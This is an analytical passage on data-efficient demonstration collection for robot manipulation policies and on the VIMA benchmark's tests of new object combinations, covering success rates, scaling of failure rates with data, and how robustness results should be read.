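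The researchers then varied the objects' position and rotation for only those seven cells, and after that the lighting. Testing every combination of object, position and rotation five times would have taken 1,920 trials. Sampling from the seven cells took 120 trials per round. As they added data, success on the reduced set of combinations came close to success on the full set.

With all the attributes varied, the method reached about 85% to 95% success with 6,000 to 8,000 demonstrations. Training on 32,000 demonstrations clustered around typical scenes gave only 40.1% success at picking and placing. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their method needs five to ten times fewer demonstrations overall.

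Part of that saving comes from comparing the method with clustered data, which contain few examples of unusual scenes. Demonstrations spread roughly evenly over the combinations are a better comparison, and against them the saving was about two- to threefold for objects alone. The method also uses the test results to decide what to collect and gives more demonstrations to difficult cells, and its scores include cells that were in training. The results are therefore better evidence of efficient data collection than of success on unseen combinations.

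The clustered data do show that collecting more of the same kind of demonstration brings diminishing returns. When only the objects varied, the failure rate fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.291, where N is the number of demonstrations. When position and lighting varied too, the exponent was −0.101. If these trends continued, halving the failure rate would take about 11 times as many demonstrations in the first case and more than 900 times as many in the second. The second figure is far outside the range tested, so it is an illustration of the trend, not a forecast.

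The choice of attributes matters too. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a lamp that can stand on either side of the table and point left or right. Training might include a lamp on the left pointing right and one on the right pointing left, both of which light the object, but a lamp on the left pointing left leaves it in the dark. Describing the lighting by the direction of the shadow avoids this problem, and the policy did generalise to new shadow directions. Xiao and colleagues left out colour because it had little effect on success in their tasks, but colour would matter for a robot that has to tell a red cup from a blue one.

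### An earlier benchmark with broad coverage

Robot policies had already passed a test of new combinations in 2022, after training on far more data. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, a simulated benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The first changes only where objects stand, the second combines familiar objects and textures in new ways, the third adds new objects and textures, and the fourth adds new tasks. The policies trained on 650,000 demonstrations of 13 tasks.

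The largest VIMA model scored 81.5% on both of the first two levels. A comparison model that divided the image into patches, instead of receiving a list of detected objects, fell from 58.0% on the first level to 53.1% on the second. Its drop was larger in the simplest task, putting one object into another, where it fell from 79.0% to 56.5% while VIMA stayed at 100%. Broad coverage therefore didn't guarantee success with every design.

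The instructions in this benchmark mix words with pictures, which makes some tests of recombination easier. If the instruction includes a picture of the target, the policy can look for a matching object without separating texture from shape. It has no picture to match if the instruction names the colour and shape only in words.

Jiang and colleagues also tested VIMA on instructions with words hidden or swapped at random. On the level with new combinations, hiding words lowered its score from 81.5% to 81.1%, and swapping them lowered it to 78.1%. They describe this as robustness and credit the pretrained language model that reads the instructions. But they also note that swapping words could completely change the meaning of the task. If it often did, a policy that followed the words should have failed the original task much more often.

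The small drop could mean that most swaps left the task clear, or that VIMA relied mainly on the pictures and the type of task. If both objects can serve as containers, exchanging the two pictures in "put this into that" would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy that reads the instruction should then reverse which object it puts into the other.
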